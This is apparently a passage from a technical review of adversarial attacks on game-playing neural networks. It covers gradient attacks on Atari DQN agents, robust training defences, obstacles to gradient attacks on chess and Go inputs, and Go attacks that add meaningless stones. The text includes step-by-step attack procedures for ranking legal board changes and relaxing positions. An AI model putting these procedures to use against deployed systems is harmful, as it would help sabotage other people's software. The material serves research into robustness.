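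### FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner on the same agents

Li, Pan and Cambria also ran all three attacks on the same DQN agents in Pong, Seaquest, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby. Their score gives equal weight to two quantities. The first is the share of the possible return that the agent lost. The second is the share of attacks that changed the action minus the share of frames attacked, which favors attacks on fewer frames. A perfect attack would score close to 1. The table shows their scores averaged over the five games.

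| When the attacker intervenes | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the game | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| When Lin and colleagues' gap is large | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| When a trained attacker chooses | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

PGD has only a small lead over FGSM. With evenly spread attacks, it did better in three games, worse in Seaquest and the same in Fishing Derby. Each figure comes from three test runs, so the difference in the first row could easily be noise. Carlini–Wagner did poorly mostly because its perturbations were smaller. It searches for the smallest perturbation that works, while the other two use the budget they are given, and its altered frames were the closest to the originals. After Li, Pan and Cambria retrained the agents against PGD, Carlini–Wagner produced the lowest return in four of the five games.

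Against an ordinary agent, PGD may also do no more damage than an older attack. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked standard DQN agents with ten steps of PGD and with the attack of Huang and colleagues. Both attacks lower the probability of the agent's best action. At a budget of 1/255, both reduced the return to the minimum in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. In Bank Heist, the return fell from 1,317 to 22 under PGD and to 0 under the older attack. This budget is about four times the 0.001 used in the early experiments. A perturbation this large survives conversion to 8 bits, but people are very unlikely to see it.

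### Where the numbers stand for ordinary agents

Standard training has not made agents noticeably safer since 2017. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) used FGSM on four Breakout agents trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO. The agents averaged between 356 and 427 points without an attack and between 34 and 41 under attack, a loss of 90% to 92% for each. DQN was no more vulnerable than the rest, but losses this large leave little room for differences to show.

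Comparisons between studies need care. Li, Zhang and colleagues limit the maximum norm of the perturbation, while He and colleagues limit its $L_2$ norm, so their budgets are not interchangeable. Sun and colleagues point out that some widely used robust agents play a simpler version of the Atari games than the traditional one. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, describe the field as fragmented, with attack settings, budgets and metrics that vary from study to study. They propose a shared testing library, but so far they have applied it to a lunar lander task with 8 input numbers and a driving task with 25, neither of which uses screen images.

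### Agents trained to resist

The obvious defence is to train on attacked frames. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent this way, and it withstood FGSM even with larger perturbations than those used in training. They warned that it might still fail against other attacks. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that DQN agents trained with half their frames attacked mostly collapsed under strong PGD. SA-DQN, their margin-based training method, did much better in most games. Raising PGD from 10 to 50 steps made no further difference to their most robust agents.

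Li, Zhang and colleagues compared SA-DQN with several successors, all trained for a budget of 1/255. Their own, CAR-DQN, trains on the worst error that an allowed perturbation can cause in the Q-values and gives extra weight to the frames where this error is largest. These are the average returns over 50 episodes of PGD:

| Game | Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
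| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 |
| Pong | CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Freeway | CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| Bank Heist | Standard DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank Heist | CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,332 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

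PGD barely lowers these agents' returns at the perturbation budget used in training, and robustness hasn't made them worse at normal play. RoadRunner is the exception at larger budgets, where CAR-DQN loses 42% of its return at 3/255 and 68% at 5/255. An older method, RADIAL-DQN, does better at those two budgets, scoring 42,162 and 23,248 points respectively.

An agent's robustness depends heavily on how its training estimates the worst case. Training can use PGD, which finds a harmful perturbation but perhaps not the most harmful one, or it can calculate an upper bound on the harm any allowed perturbation could do. Li, Zhang and colleagues used a bound for the agents in the table. When they trained CAR-DQN with PGD instead, it still scored 21.0 in Pong at 1/255, but its score fell to 16.8 at 3/255 and −21.0 at 5/255.

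The extra steps of PGD are also more useful against robust agents than against ordinary ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six robust agents in each of the four games. At 5/255, PGD left a lower return than the older attack of Huang and colleagues in 18 of the 24 cases, a higher one in three and the same in three. Some gaps were wide. In RoadRunner, the CAR-DQN agent trained against PGD scored 2,574 under PGD and 23,218 under the older attack. But in Pong, RADIAL-DQN kept its full 21.0 under PGD and dropped to 4.9 under the older attack, so testing with PGD alone would have missed a weakness.

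Bounds can also certify a frame by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the agent's action there. In 2021, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner attack to change the actions of SA-DQN agents with perturbations smaller than the certified 1/255. The proofs still stand, because each certificate covers only one frame and some frames have none. Li, Zhang and colleagues could certify about 82% of frames for the bound-trained SA-DQN agent in RoadRunner, and none for the version trained with PGD. Korkmaz also found that the perturbations that fooled robust agents had more of their energy in broad patterns, and less in fine detail, than those that fooled ordinary agents. Korkmaz counted changed actions, so the number of points lost is unknown.

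### Stronger aims and different pictures

High returns under PGD can overstate an agent's robustness, because the usual loss only pushes the agent away from its best action. He et al. attacked twelve robust Pong agents, combining four training algorithms with three defences. FGSM barely affected them, leaving average returns between 16 and 20. The attack of Sun et al., which uses a trained adversary to steer the agent, brought the average return below zero, a losing score, for eleven of the twelve. He et al.'s own attack, a network that generates each perturbation based on the previous ones, did so for all twelve. Plain FGSM was evidently weak more because of its loss than because of its gradient step.

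Some recent defences clean the frame before the agent acts on it. DP-DQN does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, and combines it with a cautious policy. When Sun, Liu and colleagues ran PGD against DP-DQN in Freeway, the agent's return was 30.0 at a budget of 1/255 and 29.0 at 15/255. PGD changed the agent's action in only about 3% of steps at either budget, though the larger perturbation is plainly visible.

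Their own attack, SHIFT, drops the limit on pixel changes. It generates a believable next frame with a diffusion model, and at each step follows the gradient of the victim's Q-values towards frames that lead to a bad action. One version cut DP-DQN's return in Freeway to 21.8 by changing 23% of its actions. A second version, which builds a consistent but imaginary course of the game, changed 51% and cut the return to 10.6. Rotating the picture by one degree changed 27% of the actions, more than the first version of SHIFT, but the agent still scored 27.2. In Pong, SHIFT beat every defence that Sun, Liu and colleagues tried, including CAR-DQN, whose return fell to −20.8.

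Like FGSM and PGD, SHIFT uses gradients and needs the victim's weights, but it succeeds by showing the agent a different situation. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians from a crossing, and a human driver who saw only that picture would also keep going. SHIFT is a serious threat to an agent that relies on a camera, but, like the fake ball in Pong, it is weaker evidence that the flaw in image classifiers carries over to games. The best evidence that it does comes from ordinary agents that fail completely after a change of 1/255, which leaves the picture looking the same.

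## Why a gradient step does not produce a legal board position

An Atari frame is still a valid picture after every pixel value changes by 1/255. A board position can't be changed by such a small amount, because a square either holds a knight or it doesn't. FGSM and PGD can compute a step for a chess or Go network because its input is an array of numbers, but the resulting array doesn't represent a position that could arise in a game.

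### How a position becomes numbers

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, gives its network 112 planes of 8 × 8 squares, or 7,168 numbers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which examines how one of these networks solves chess puzzles, lists what the planes contain. For the current position, 12 planes show where each side's pieces of each type stand, and a thirteenth marks whether the position is a repetition. Each of the seven previous positions has its own 13 planes, which brings the total to 104. Four more planes hold the castling rights, one shows whose turn it is, and one counts the half-moves (single turns by one player) since the last capture or pawn move. The last two are constants left over from an older design.

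The board history in the input complicates even a legal change. If an attacker moves a knight that has stood on the same square for eight positions, the seven earlier boards have to change too, or the input shows the knight reaching its new square by an illegal move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) avoids this by using a version of Leela fine-tuned to take only the current board as input. lczerolens, an open-source library for studying Leela networks, has settings that fill the missing history with copies of the current board or with zeros. These inputs are convenient but slightly unrealistic, since the board changes every turn in a real game.

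Other chess programs store the move history more compactly. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* takes 52 input planes, which represent the last eight half-moves only by their starting and finishing squares. It also has a plane that shows all of a player's pieces together, so moving one piece changes at least four inputs.

Many recent Leela networks are transformers, the design used in large language models. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), each of the 64 squares is a token, a vector of 112 numbers that describes the piece on that square in the current position and the previous seven, along with general facts such as castling rights. The network multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, so a gradient can be computed for each of the 112 numbers.

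*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers that read each position as text. The text is in FEN, a standard notation that lists the contents of the board rank by rank, expanded to a fixed length of 77 symbols. The network uses a table to replace each symbol with an embedding, a learned vector of 1,024 numbers in the largest model. The symbols have no gradient, because there is nothing halfway between the letter for a knight and the letter for a bishop. Gradients exist only for the embeddings, which total 78,848 numbers per position, and an embedding that FGSM has shifted will almost never match any symbol in the table.

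Go programs often add facts that they calculate from the board to the network's input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes the original input of KataGo, a leading open-source program, as 18 planes and ten numbers about the whole game. Besides the stones, the planes mark the last five moves, stones with one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points), and stones that a forced sequence called a ladder would capture. By 2024 the input had grown to 22 planes and 19 such numbers, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

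These extra planes make the inputs depend on one another. When a player puts a stone in an empty part of the board, the record of the last five moves shifts by one plane, which alone changes ten inputs. If the stone touches other stones, their liberties may change as well. The stone planes are labelled "own" and "opponent", so every stone on the board switches planes when the turn passes.

### A hundredth of a knight

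If an attacker applies FGSM with ε = 0.01 to a Leela position in which the player to move has a knight on f3, the input for that knight might drop from 1 to 0.99. The other eleven piece planes also change at f3, so the square may now have a value of 0.01 in a bishop plane and −0.01 in the enemy queen plane. An empty square may have a value of 0.01 in a knight plane. The seven earlier boards in the input receive different fractions. The plane for an available castling right, which should have the same value on every square, becomes 0.99 on some squares and 1.01 on others.

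PGD usually keeps each input between 0 and 1, as *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes. This prevents negative values but still allows fractions. A fraction is a valid brightness for a pixel, but it has no meaning in a piece plane, where each square is either 1 (the piece is there) or 0 (it is not).

The attacker could try rounding each input to the nearest whole number, but values in a piece plane can only change in steps of 1, so any change smaller than 0.5 disappears and the original position comes back. Atari frames have finer steps. Rounding them to 8 bits also erases the tiny perturbation that Huang and colleagues used, but a change of 0.01 would survive as two or three steps of brightness.

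A larger ε doesn't solve this. With ε = 0.6, rounding flips every input whose gradient points towards the opposite value. If half the inputs flip, the average square ends up with six pieces on it.

A small change can survive rounding in the few inputs that have more than two possible values. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* divides its move counter by 100, so adding 0.01 to all 64 copies of it represents one more half-move. The Go program in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) records the age of each stone as $e^{-0.1t}$, where $t$ is the number of moves since it was placed. Stones aged five and six moves have the values 0.61 and 0.55, so a change of 0.01 rounds back to the original. Beyond about 16 moves, the values are close enough that a change of 0.01 can round to the next age. The result could be a legal game with its older moves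 in a different order, but only if no two stones end up with the same age.

### What the rules take away from FGSM

Keeping to legal positions weakens an attack, as a toy evaluator illustrates. Suppose its output is a weighted sum of Leela's 7,168 inputs, with a mean absolute weight of 0.01. FGSM with ε = 0.01 shifts the output by 7,168 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.72. Moving one piece changes two inputs, from 1 to 0 on the old square and from 0 to 1 on the new one. Each change is 100 times larger than FGSM's change to a single input, but with weights of average size, the two together shift the output by at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02.

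The table lists other changes to the same evaluator. The last column applies if the weights are all the same size but have random signs.

| Change | Inputs changed | Change to each | Shift if every contribution has the same sign | Typical shift if the signs are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7,168 | 0.01 | 0.72 | – |
| FGSM, keeping inputs between 0 and 1 | About 3,584 | 0.01 | 0.36 | – |
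| One piece moved on the current board | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| One piece moved on all eight boards | 16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| One castling right removed | 64 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| One half-move added to the counter (divided by 100) | 64 | 0.01 | 0.0064 | 0.0008 |

Keeping the inputs between 0 and 1 halves the effect of FGSM because a 0 can only rise and a 1 can only fall, which is the wrong direction for about half the inputs. All 64 inputs for the castling right have to fall together, and their contributions will mostly cancel unless the weights happen to have the same sign. The castling right may therefore have less effect than the fourth column suggests.

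An attacker moving pieces on the current board would need about 36 moves whose effects all add in the same direction to match FGSM's 0.72, but a chess game starts with only 32 pieces. FGSM is strong because it coordinates thousands of tiny changes to the input, and the rules of chess allow almost no changes that small.

Moving a piece is a change 100 times larger than the FGSM perturbation by the maximum norm but 36 times smaller by the $L_1$ norm, so choosing a different norm doesn't make the two kinds of change comparable.

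The toy understates how much one piece can change a real network's output, because some inputs matter far more than average. *Deep Pepper* (2018), which describes an experimental chess program, gives an example in which placing the white queen on f3 instead of g3 changes the evaluation from −500 to +500 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Under the formula that Ruoss and colleagues use to convert centipawns to winning chances, this is a rise from 14% to 86%. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, the change is about 1.45, over 70 times the toy's 0.02.

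Convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition, can evidently learn many such sudden jumps, although *Deep Pepper* concludes that they cannot. AlphaZero's chess network is convolutional, and it solved 82% of 10,000 chess puzzles when Ruoss and colleagues had it choose moves by its value estimates alone, without tree search. To solve them, it had to give quite different values to positions that differ by a single move.

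One legal change can move a network's evaluation a long way, but usually the evaluation should change that much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of chess positions one random move apart. The text describing the pieces was at least 90% alike in each pair, yet the evaluations by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, differed by at least 80 centipawns. An attacker needs a change that moves the network's evaluation while the correct evaluation stays the same. A large gradient doesn't show whether the correct evaluation also changes, because it measures only how sensitive the network is.

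### Testing the space between positions

One way to keep using FGSM and PGD is to accept the fractions and treat the attack as a test of how smoothly the network behaves around real positions. Such a test of an off-board perturbation would go as follows:

1. Encode a real position as an array of decimal numbers, and record the network's value estimate and top move.
2. Choose a loss and compute its gradient with respect to every input.
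3. Take an FGSM step, or several PGD steps, within the budget.
4. Run the network on the altered array and compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

The result describes how the network behaves close to a legal position, not how it handles other legal positions. Two different piece placements differ by 1 in at least one input, so perturbations of less than 0.5 per input around one never overlap with those around the other. A network could give a constant output within 0.49 of every legal position and still misjudge some of those positions, or it could evaluate every legal position correctly and fail when a knight input rises from 0 to 0.01. A defence that makes a network robust to these small perturbations may therefore do nothing about blunders in real games. It also need not make the network play worse, because it doesn't force neighbouring legal positions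 to have similar values.

The test requires the network's weights and a way to feed it arbitrary numbers. For each plane, Leela Chess Zero's C++ interface accepts only a list of marked squares and one value that they all share. A user can change every knight in a plane from 1 to 1.01, but can't set e5 to 0.01 while leaving two other knights at 1. lczerolens removes this limit by converting a position into a 112 × 8 × 8 array in PyTorch, a standard neural network toolkit that also computes gradients.

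A researcher with a private copy of the network can feed it an altered encoding that matches no legal position. To do the same during a game, an attacker would have to change the encoded position in the program's memory before the network ran. Someone with that much control could change the program's move directly.

### Ranking legal changes by their gradients

The gradient can also help an attacker to choose among legal changes. If $x$ is the input for the current position and $x'$ the input for a changed one, a first-order estimate of the effect on the loss is

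$$J(x') - J(x) \approx \nabla_x J(x) \cdot (x' - x).$$

For piece planes, the estimated change in loss is the sum of the gradients of the inputs that switch on minus the sum of those that switch off. If the gradient is +0.3 for a knight on e5 and −0.1 for the knight on f3, moving the knight from f3 to e5 should raise the loss by about 0.4. For a text transformer, the attacker also has to multiply the gradient for each changed symbol by the difference between its new and old embeddings.

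A full attack would work like this:

1. Compute the gradient once, at the original position.
2. List the legal single-piece changes and encode each one completely, including the history and any calculated planes.
3. Estimate the effect of each change and sort the list.
4. Run the network on the best 20, say, and keep the one with the largest measured effect.
5. Use a stronger program to check that the correct evaluation hasn't changed.

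A board with all 32 pieces has 32 empty squares, so there are 1,024 ways to move one piece to an empty square, some of them illegal. The ranking cuts 1,024 evaluations to 20, but Leela Chess Zero typically evaluates up to 512 positions in one batch, so an attacker could check all 1,024 in two batches without any gradient. The ranking is more useful when the attacker makes two changes at once, which gives about 524,000 combinations, or roughly 1,000 batches.

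The attacker needs the weights of the target network or a surrogate to compute the gradient. The final input is an ordinary position, so the attacker can enter it through the target program's normal interface. Making the position arise in a game is harder, because it also depends on the opponent's moves.

Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) come closest to this method in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, although they don't study board games. Their agents observe a list of whole numbers. The researchers run FGSM on one number at a time with a whole-number ε, so the altered observation still consists of whole numbers. They use the gradient only to decide whether to raise or lower the number. To choose which number to attack, they build a complete model of how the agent would behave if they altered that number in every state, then calculate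 how much the attack changes the probability of a chosen event, such as a collision.

In one small example, the agent's position is a number from 0 to 4 and its policy never takes it to 2. If the attacker adds 1 to the observation whenever the true position is 1, the agent is certain to reach 2. Calculating this attack requires the weights and a full model of the environment. The exact rules of chess amount to such a model, but chess has far too many positions to work through them all, so an attacker on a chess network would have to check candidates individually.

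### When the ranking misleads

The estimate assumes that the network stays roughly linear as an input changes from 0 to 1. That change is larger than an ordinary FGSM step, and the work on linear restrictions found that image classifiers leave their linear region even within an ordinary step.

Suppose one unit in a chess network detects a white knight on f7 attacking a black queen on d8. Its output is

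$$h = \max(0,\; n + q - 1.5),$$

where $n$ is 1 if the knight is on f7 and $q$ is 1 if the queen is on d8. With the queen there and the knight elsewhere, the sum is −0.5, so the unit is off and its gradient is zero. The ranking predicts that bringing the knight to f7 has no effect through this unit. In fact the sum rises to 0.5. If the evaluation adds 1.6 times the unit's output, White's evaluation goes up by 0.8.

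The estimate can also be too high. If another unit raises the evaluation at a slope of 2 but levels off once it has added 0.1, the estimated rise is 2 and the actual rise is 0.1.

Running the network on the shortlist reveals the second mistake but not the first, because the knight move never gets onto the shortlist. Adding some randomly chosen changes is a precaution that takes little compute. If they regularly do more damage than the top-ranked ones, the gradient isn't helping.

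The formula also estimates the effect of two changes at once by adding their separate effects, but the knight on f7 affects this unit only while the queen is on d8. Two moves can have a large effect together even if neither has any effect alone, and the gradient at the original position may not show this.

### Relaxing the board and projecting back

If PGD projects onto the set of legal positions, an attack with steps smaller than 0.5 per input never leaves its starting point. Each step lands nearer to the original position than to any other arrangement of the pieces, so the projection returns it there, and the next step fails in the same way.

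The attacker therefore has to put off the projection to legal positions until the end. For a network that reads only the current board, the procedure would be:

1. Describe each square by 13 numbers, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece and one for "empty". They can't be negative and must add up to 1.
2. Run PGD on these numbers. After each step, return every square to the nearest set of 13 numbers that meets those two conditions.
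3. When PGD finishes, give each square whichever of its 13 options has the largest number.
4. Repair the board so that each side has exactly one king, no pawn stands on the first or last rank, and the position breaks no other rule.
5. Encode the repaired position from scratch, run the network on it, and check the correct evaluation with a stronger program.

This lets a square change gradually from one piece to another. A knight can become 0.8 of a knight and 0.2 of a bishop, then 0.6 and 0.4, and finally a bishop once the bishop's share is larger. But the search can also stop partway. The loss may be highest at half a knight and low for both a whole knight and an empty square, so that rounding in either direction undoes what PGD gained.

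Repairing the board after a gradient step is harder than projecting an image, which only requires clipping each pixel value separately. The rules of chess link squares across the whole board, so finding the nearest legal position is a search problem. In Go, the program must also recalculate the liberty and ladder planes after the repair, and they may change in ways that were not part of the PGD step.

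It isn't obvious when PGD would be worth the extra effort. If the evaluator is linear and the attacker may change only one square, the best relaxed solution makes only the single most effective change, which the gradient ranking finds in one pass. PGD can do better only where the network is strongly curved, but there the network's output for a fractional piece is a poor guide to its output for a whole one. PGD needs the same access as the ranking, except that the attacker's own copy of the network must accept fractional inputs during the search.

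### The missing experiment

No published paper or thesis appears to apply FGSM or PGD to the input of a chess, Go, Othello, Connect Four or Gomoku network and report how often the attack succeeds, so there is no success rate to compare with those from Atari. *Deep Pepper* says that its encoding, which replaces the piece planes with 353 calculated features, is immune to adversarial attacks, but it leaves the proof to later experiments.

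The closest gradient-based result comes from *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026), which changes a chess network's hidden layers instead of its input and makes it play better. The paper uses Maia, a family of networks trained to predict human moves. For each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), it uses gradients from 40 puzzles to calculate a fixed set of 384 numbers, which are added to the network's hidden layers. On new puzzles, this multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average. A chess policy evidently responds to many small coordinated changes, but the study doesn't show whether changes to the input planes would have a similar effect, or whether an attacker could use them to cause blunders.

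FGSM would probably work on an ordinary chess or Go network if the perturbed input did not have to represent a legal position. The network has thousands of inputs, and in standard training they are almost always zero or one, so there is no reason to expect sensible outputs for values in between. This is a guess based on the linear argument and the Atari results.

Researchers who attack board-game networks have mostly not needed gradients. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests whether networks that learn chess from lists of moves can be made to produce an illegal move. One of its attacks uses a probe, a small extra model that reads the network's internal representation of the board. The attacker plays whichever legal move makes the probe's error largest. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so the attacker can easily try them all.

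In other cases, the model's interface doesn't provide gradients. Hu and colleagues tested commercial language models of this kind as chess evaluators. They changed the positions in ways that should leave the evaluation the same or alter it predictably, and compared the models' answers.

Lan and colleagues had the weights of the Go programs they attacked but didn't use gradients, objecting that gradient attacks don't apply directly to discrete inputs. That objection doesn't rule out indirect methods such as gradient ranking, which they didn't try. They also point out that any change to a Go board is visible, so an attacker can't define a harmless change as one with a small norm. Every method that produces a legal position has this problem, because the attacker must still show that the added or moved pieces don't change the correct answer. Lan and colleagues searched for extra stones that met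 this condition.

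## Which changes to a position are harmless, and what attacks on Go and chess have found

On a board, unlike in an image, the size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmless. Suppose Black has surrounded a group of white Go stones whose only remaining space is three empty points in a row. Adding a single black stone on the middle point kills the whole group and may decide the game. Adding the same stone deep inside territory that clearly belongs to one side usually does nothing.

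An attack on a board-game network therefore needs a separate test of whether a change to the position is harmless. To show that a value network is wrong, the attacker only needs the correct evaluation to stay the same. Attacking a policy network also requires knowing which moves are still good, because two positions with the same winning chances can call for different moves.

### Adding stones that do nothing

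Lan and colleagues devised such a test for Go. They take a position $s$ from a recorded game and add two turns to get a new position $s'$. In the one-stone attack, one of the turns is a pass, so the board gains a single stone. In the two-stone attack, the turns add one black stone and one white one. The same player is still to move, and the new position is legal because players could reach it from $s$ by taking those two turns.

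A strong program, the examiner, then judges whether the stones matter. Lan and colleagues use a large KataGo network with 800 simulations per position. The examiner's estimate $V(s)$ is the winning chance of the player to move, from 0 to 1 (AlphaZero's scale runs from −1 to +1, so differences there are twice as large). Two positions count as equivalent if

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1 .$$

If the examiner estimates the player's chance of winning at 0.85 in the original position, its estimate for the altered position has to be between 0.75 and 0.95.

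In the two-stone attack, each stone must also meet the test on its own. Otherwise a black stone that raises Black's chances by 0.3 and a white stone that lowers them by 0.3 would look harmless together. A stone meets the test if playing it is worth no more than passing the turn, and Lan and colleagues call such stones "meaningless". They also place stones only in settled territory. KataGo predicts the owner of each point on a scale from −1 to 1, and they use only points with an absolute value of at least 0.8. Human players can usually see at once that a stone there achieves nothing.

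A tolerance of 0.1 is enough to let a player slip from slight favourite to slight underdog. Lan and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the ones that gave the examples people understood best. The tolerance is still small compared with the error the target must make for the attack to succeed, which is at least 0.5, or 0.7 in the stricter version.

### What counts as a mistake

For an attack on the value network, the target's own estimate $v$ has to be about right at first and badly wrong afterwards:

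$$|v(s) - V(s)| \le 0.15, \qquad |v(s') - V(s')| \ge 0.7 .$$

If the examiner puts the winning chance at 0.85 in both positions, a target that goes from 0.80 to 0.10 meets both conditions.

For an attack on the policy network, the examiner estimates $Q(s,a)$, the winning chance after a move $a$. Let $a$ be the target's top move in the original position and $a'$ its top move in the altered one. The attack succeeds if

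$$|Q(s,a) - V(s)| \le 0.15, \qquad |Q(s',a') - V(s')| \ge 0.7 ,$$

so the first move keeps the player's winning chances and the second throws most of them away. Lan and colleagues add two more conditions: $a$ must still be good in the altered position, and $a'$ must already have been bad in the original. These rule out cases in which the added stones changed which move is right. They also give a person two moves to compare, which is much easier than analysing the whole position.

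### Searching a game for one bad position

An average game yields about 600,000 altered positions to try. With 800 simulations for each, checking them all would take the examiner 480 million network evaluations per game.

To find the meaningless stones quickly, the search starts at the end of the game and works backwards. A stone that would gain something at move 250 would very probably have gained something on the same point at move 249, when the area was no more settled. Once the search finds that a stone is useful, it can therefore skip that stone in all earlier positions. Lan and colleagues prove this rule under assumptions that hold in most Go positions, such as that an extra stone never hurts its owner.

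A simple inequality then saves most of the examiner's remaining work. For a value attack to succeed, the target's estimate for $s'$ must differ from the examiner's by at least 0.7, while the examiner's estimates for $s$ and $s'$ differ by at most 0.1. It follows that

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \;\ge\; |v(s') - V(s')| - |V(s') - V(s)| \;\ge\; 0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6 .$$

The left-hand side needs only one run of the target's network on the altered position, since the examiner has already searched the original. If $V(s)$ is 0.85, the search can discard every candidate for which the target's estimate is above 0.25, which removes more than 99% of them. In policy attacks, the corresponding quick check is whether the target's new move would have been bad in the original position.

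In the strict policy attack on KataGo, the search ran the target's network on an average of 231,895 positions per game and the examiner on 707. Together, these took about 800,000 network evaluations. Running the examiner on every position the target evaluated would have taken 186 million, 232 times as many.

### Results for four Go networks

Lan and colleagues attacked the networks of KataGo and three other open-source programs: Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. The 99 games came from AlphaGo's self-play, its matches against human champions and the finals of two professional tournaments, among other sources. The table shows the share of games where the attack succeeded at the 0.7 threshold, without tree search. The two-stone figures include games where one stone was enough, because the attack tries one stone first.

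| Program | Value, one stone | Value, two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, two stones | Positions tried per game (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 86% | 94% | 55% | 82% | 231,895 |
| Leela Zero | 70% | 84% | 75% | 93% | 36,438 |
| ELF OpenGo | 65% | 87% | 77% | 88% | 31,258 |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 75% | 89% | 24,915 |

A success means that the search found at least one bad position somewhere in the game, so the 82% for KataGo is not the rate at which two harmless stones fool its network. Dividing the positions tried by the success rate gives roughly one success per 280,000 positions for KataGo, and one per 28,000 to 39,000 for the other three.

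Even a very reliable network would do badly by this measure. If it made a serious mistake on one in 300,000 altered positions, independently, a game with 600,000 such positions would have an 86% chance ($1 - e^{-2}$) of containing at least one. The Atari attacks needed only one or a few gradient computations per frame, so the two kinds of success rate are not comparable.

Some networks make these mistakes far more often than others. CGI plays about as well as ELF OpenGo, but its value network failed after an average of 45 positions, compared with 42,503 for ELF OpenGo's. The two-stone attack on KataGo also caused extreme mistakes. Even when the threshold was raised to 0.9, which requires a change almost as large as turning a win into a loss, the attack succeeded in 62% of games against the value network and 48% against the policy network.

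The success rate depends partly on which games the positions come from. The two-stone policy attack succeeded in 96% of the finals of one professional tournament, but in 80% of AlphaGo Master's games against human champions, all of which the program won. Lan and colleagues suspected that lopsided games offer few chances to lose a winning position. To test this, they had KataGo play a weaker version of itself and attacked KataGo's network in positions from those games. When the weaker player had only five simulations per move, the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games. The success rate rose as the players became more evenly matched.

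Restricting the attack to settled territory makes it harder. Across the four sources of games tested, the strict two-stone policy attack on KataGo succeeded in 80% to 100% of games with this restriction and in all games without it. A tree search of 50 simulations also makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it, and a shorter search can make KataGo's choice of move easier to attack.

### Human checks and the last move

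Three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu (a solid club player) to 5 dan (a strong amateur), reviewed 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. In one of the harder cases, a white stone could capture a black one, which looked useful but didn't change the winning chances.

The players also recognised the network's new move as a losing one in every case where the target played without tree search, and in 70% of cases where it used tree search. They saw the original move alongside the new one, which made the task easier. This shows that people can recognise the mistake once someone points it out, but not that they would have avoided it themselves.

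Many of the policy attacks work partly because the added stones change the record of recent moves. In one example, Black can capture a large group of white stones by playing at E1. After Lan and colleagues add stones at B19 and P1, KataGo plays at E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the bigger capture. If the input marks White's last real move, at E3, as the latest, KataGo's network chooses E1 without any search.

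In Go, the best reply is often close to the opponent's last move. Two wasted turns push the move at E3 further back in the record. Apart from the rules against repeating a position, the order of earlier moves doesn't change which move is best, so this would not affect a perfect player.

To measure this effect, Lan and colleagues averaged the network's move probabilities over two versions of the same board, one with the real move order and one with older moves last. On AlphaGo Zero's self-play games at the 0.5 threshold, this lowered the policy attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. Move order evidently matters a lot, but most of the attacks don't depend on it alone.

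The same method works on NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. NoGo has no human experts, so a traditional search program without a neural network took their place. This program had lost all 1,000 of its games against the target, but in 10 of 20 self-play games, the attack found a move by the target's network that the program could recognise as a mistake.

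### When the examiner has the same blind spot

The examiner is a neural network with tree search, like the programs it evaluates. In the NoGo experiment it used the target's own network, and in the attack on KataGo it was a version of KataGo. If it shares the target's weaknesses, it may misjudge the same positions the target does.

Strong Go programs have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) includes a hand-made position in which Black has several separate groups and can always win by connecting them. Whenever White plays between two groups, Black joins those two, and otherwise joins any two. A person can easily follow this rule, but KataGo loses 40% of the time when it plays Black against a copy of itself. An examiner based on KataGo might well misjudge this position.

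Choosing an examiner with a different design may not help. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defenses for Go programs: training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Newly trained attackers beat all the defended programs. Most of the reliable attacks were variants of a known one, in which the attacker captures a ring of the program's stones.

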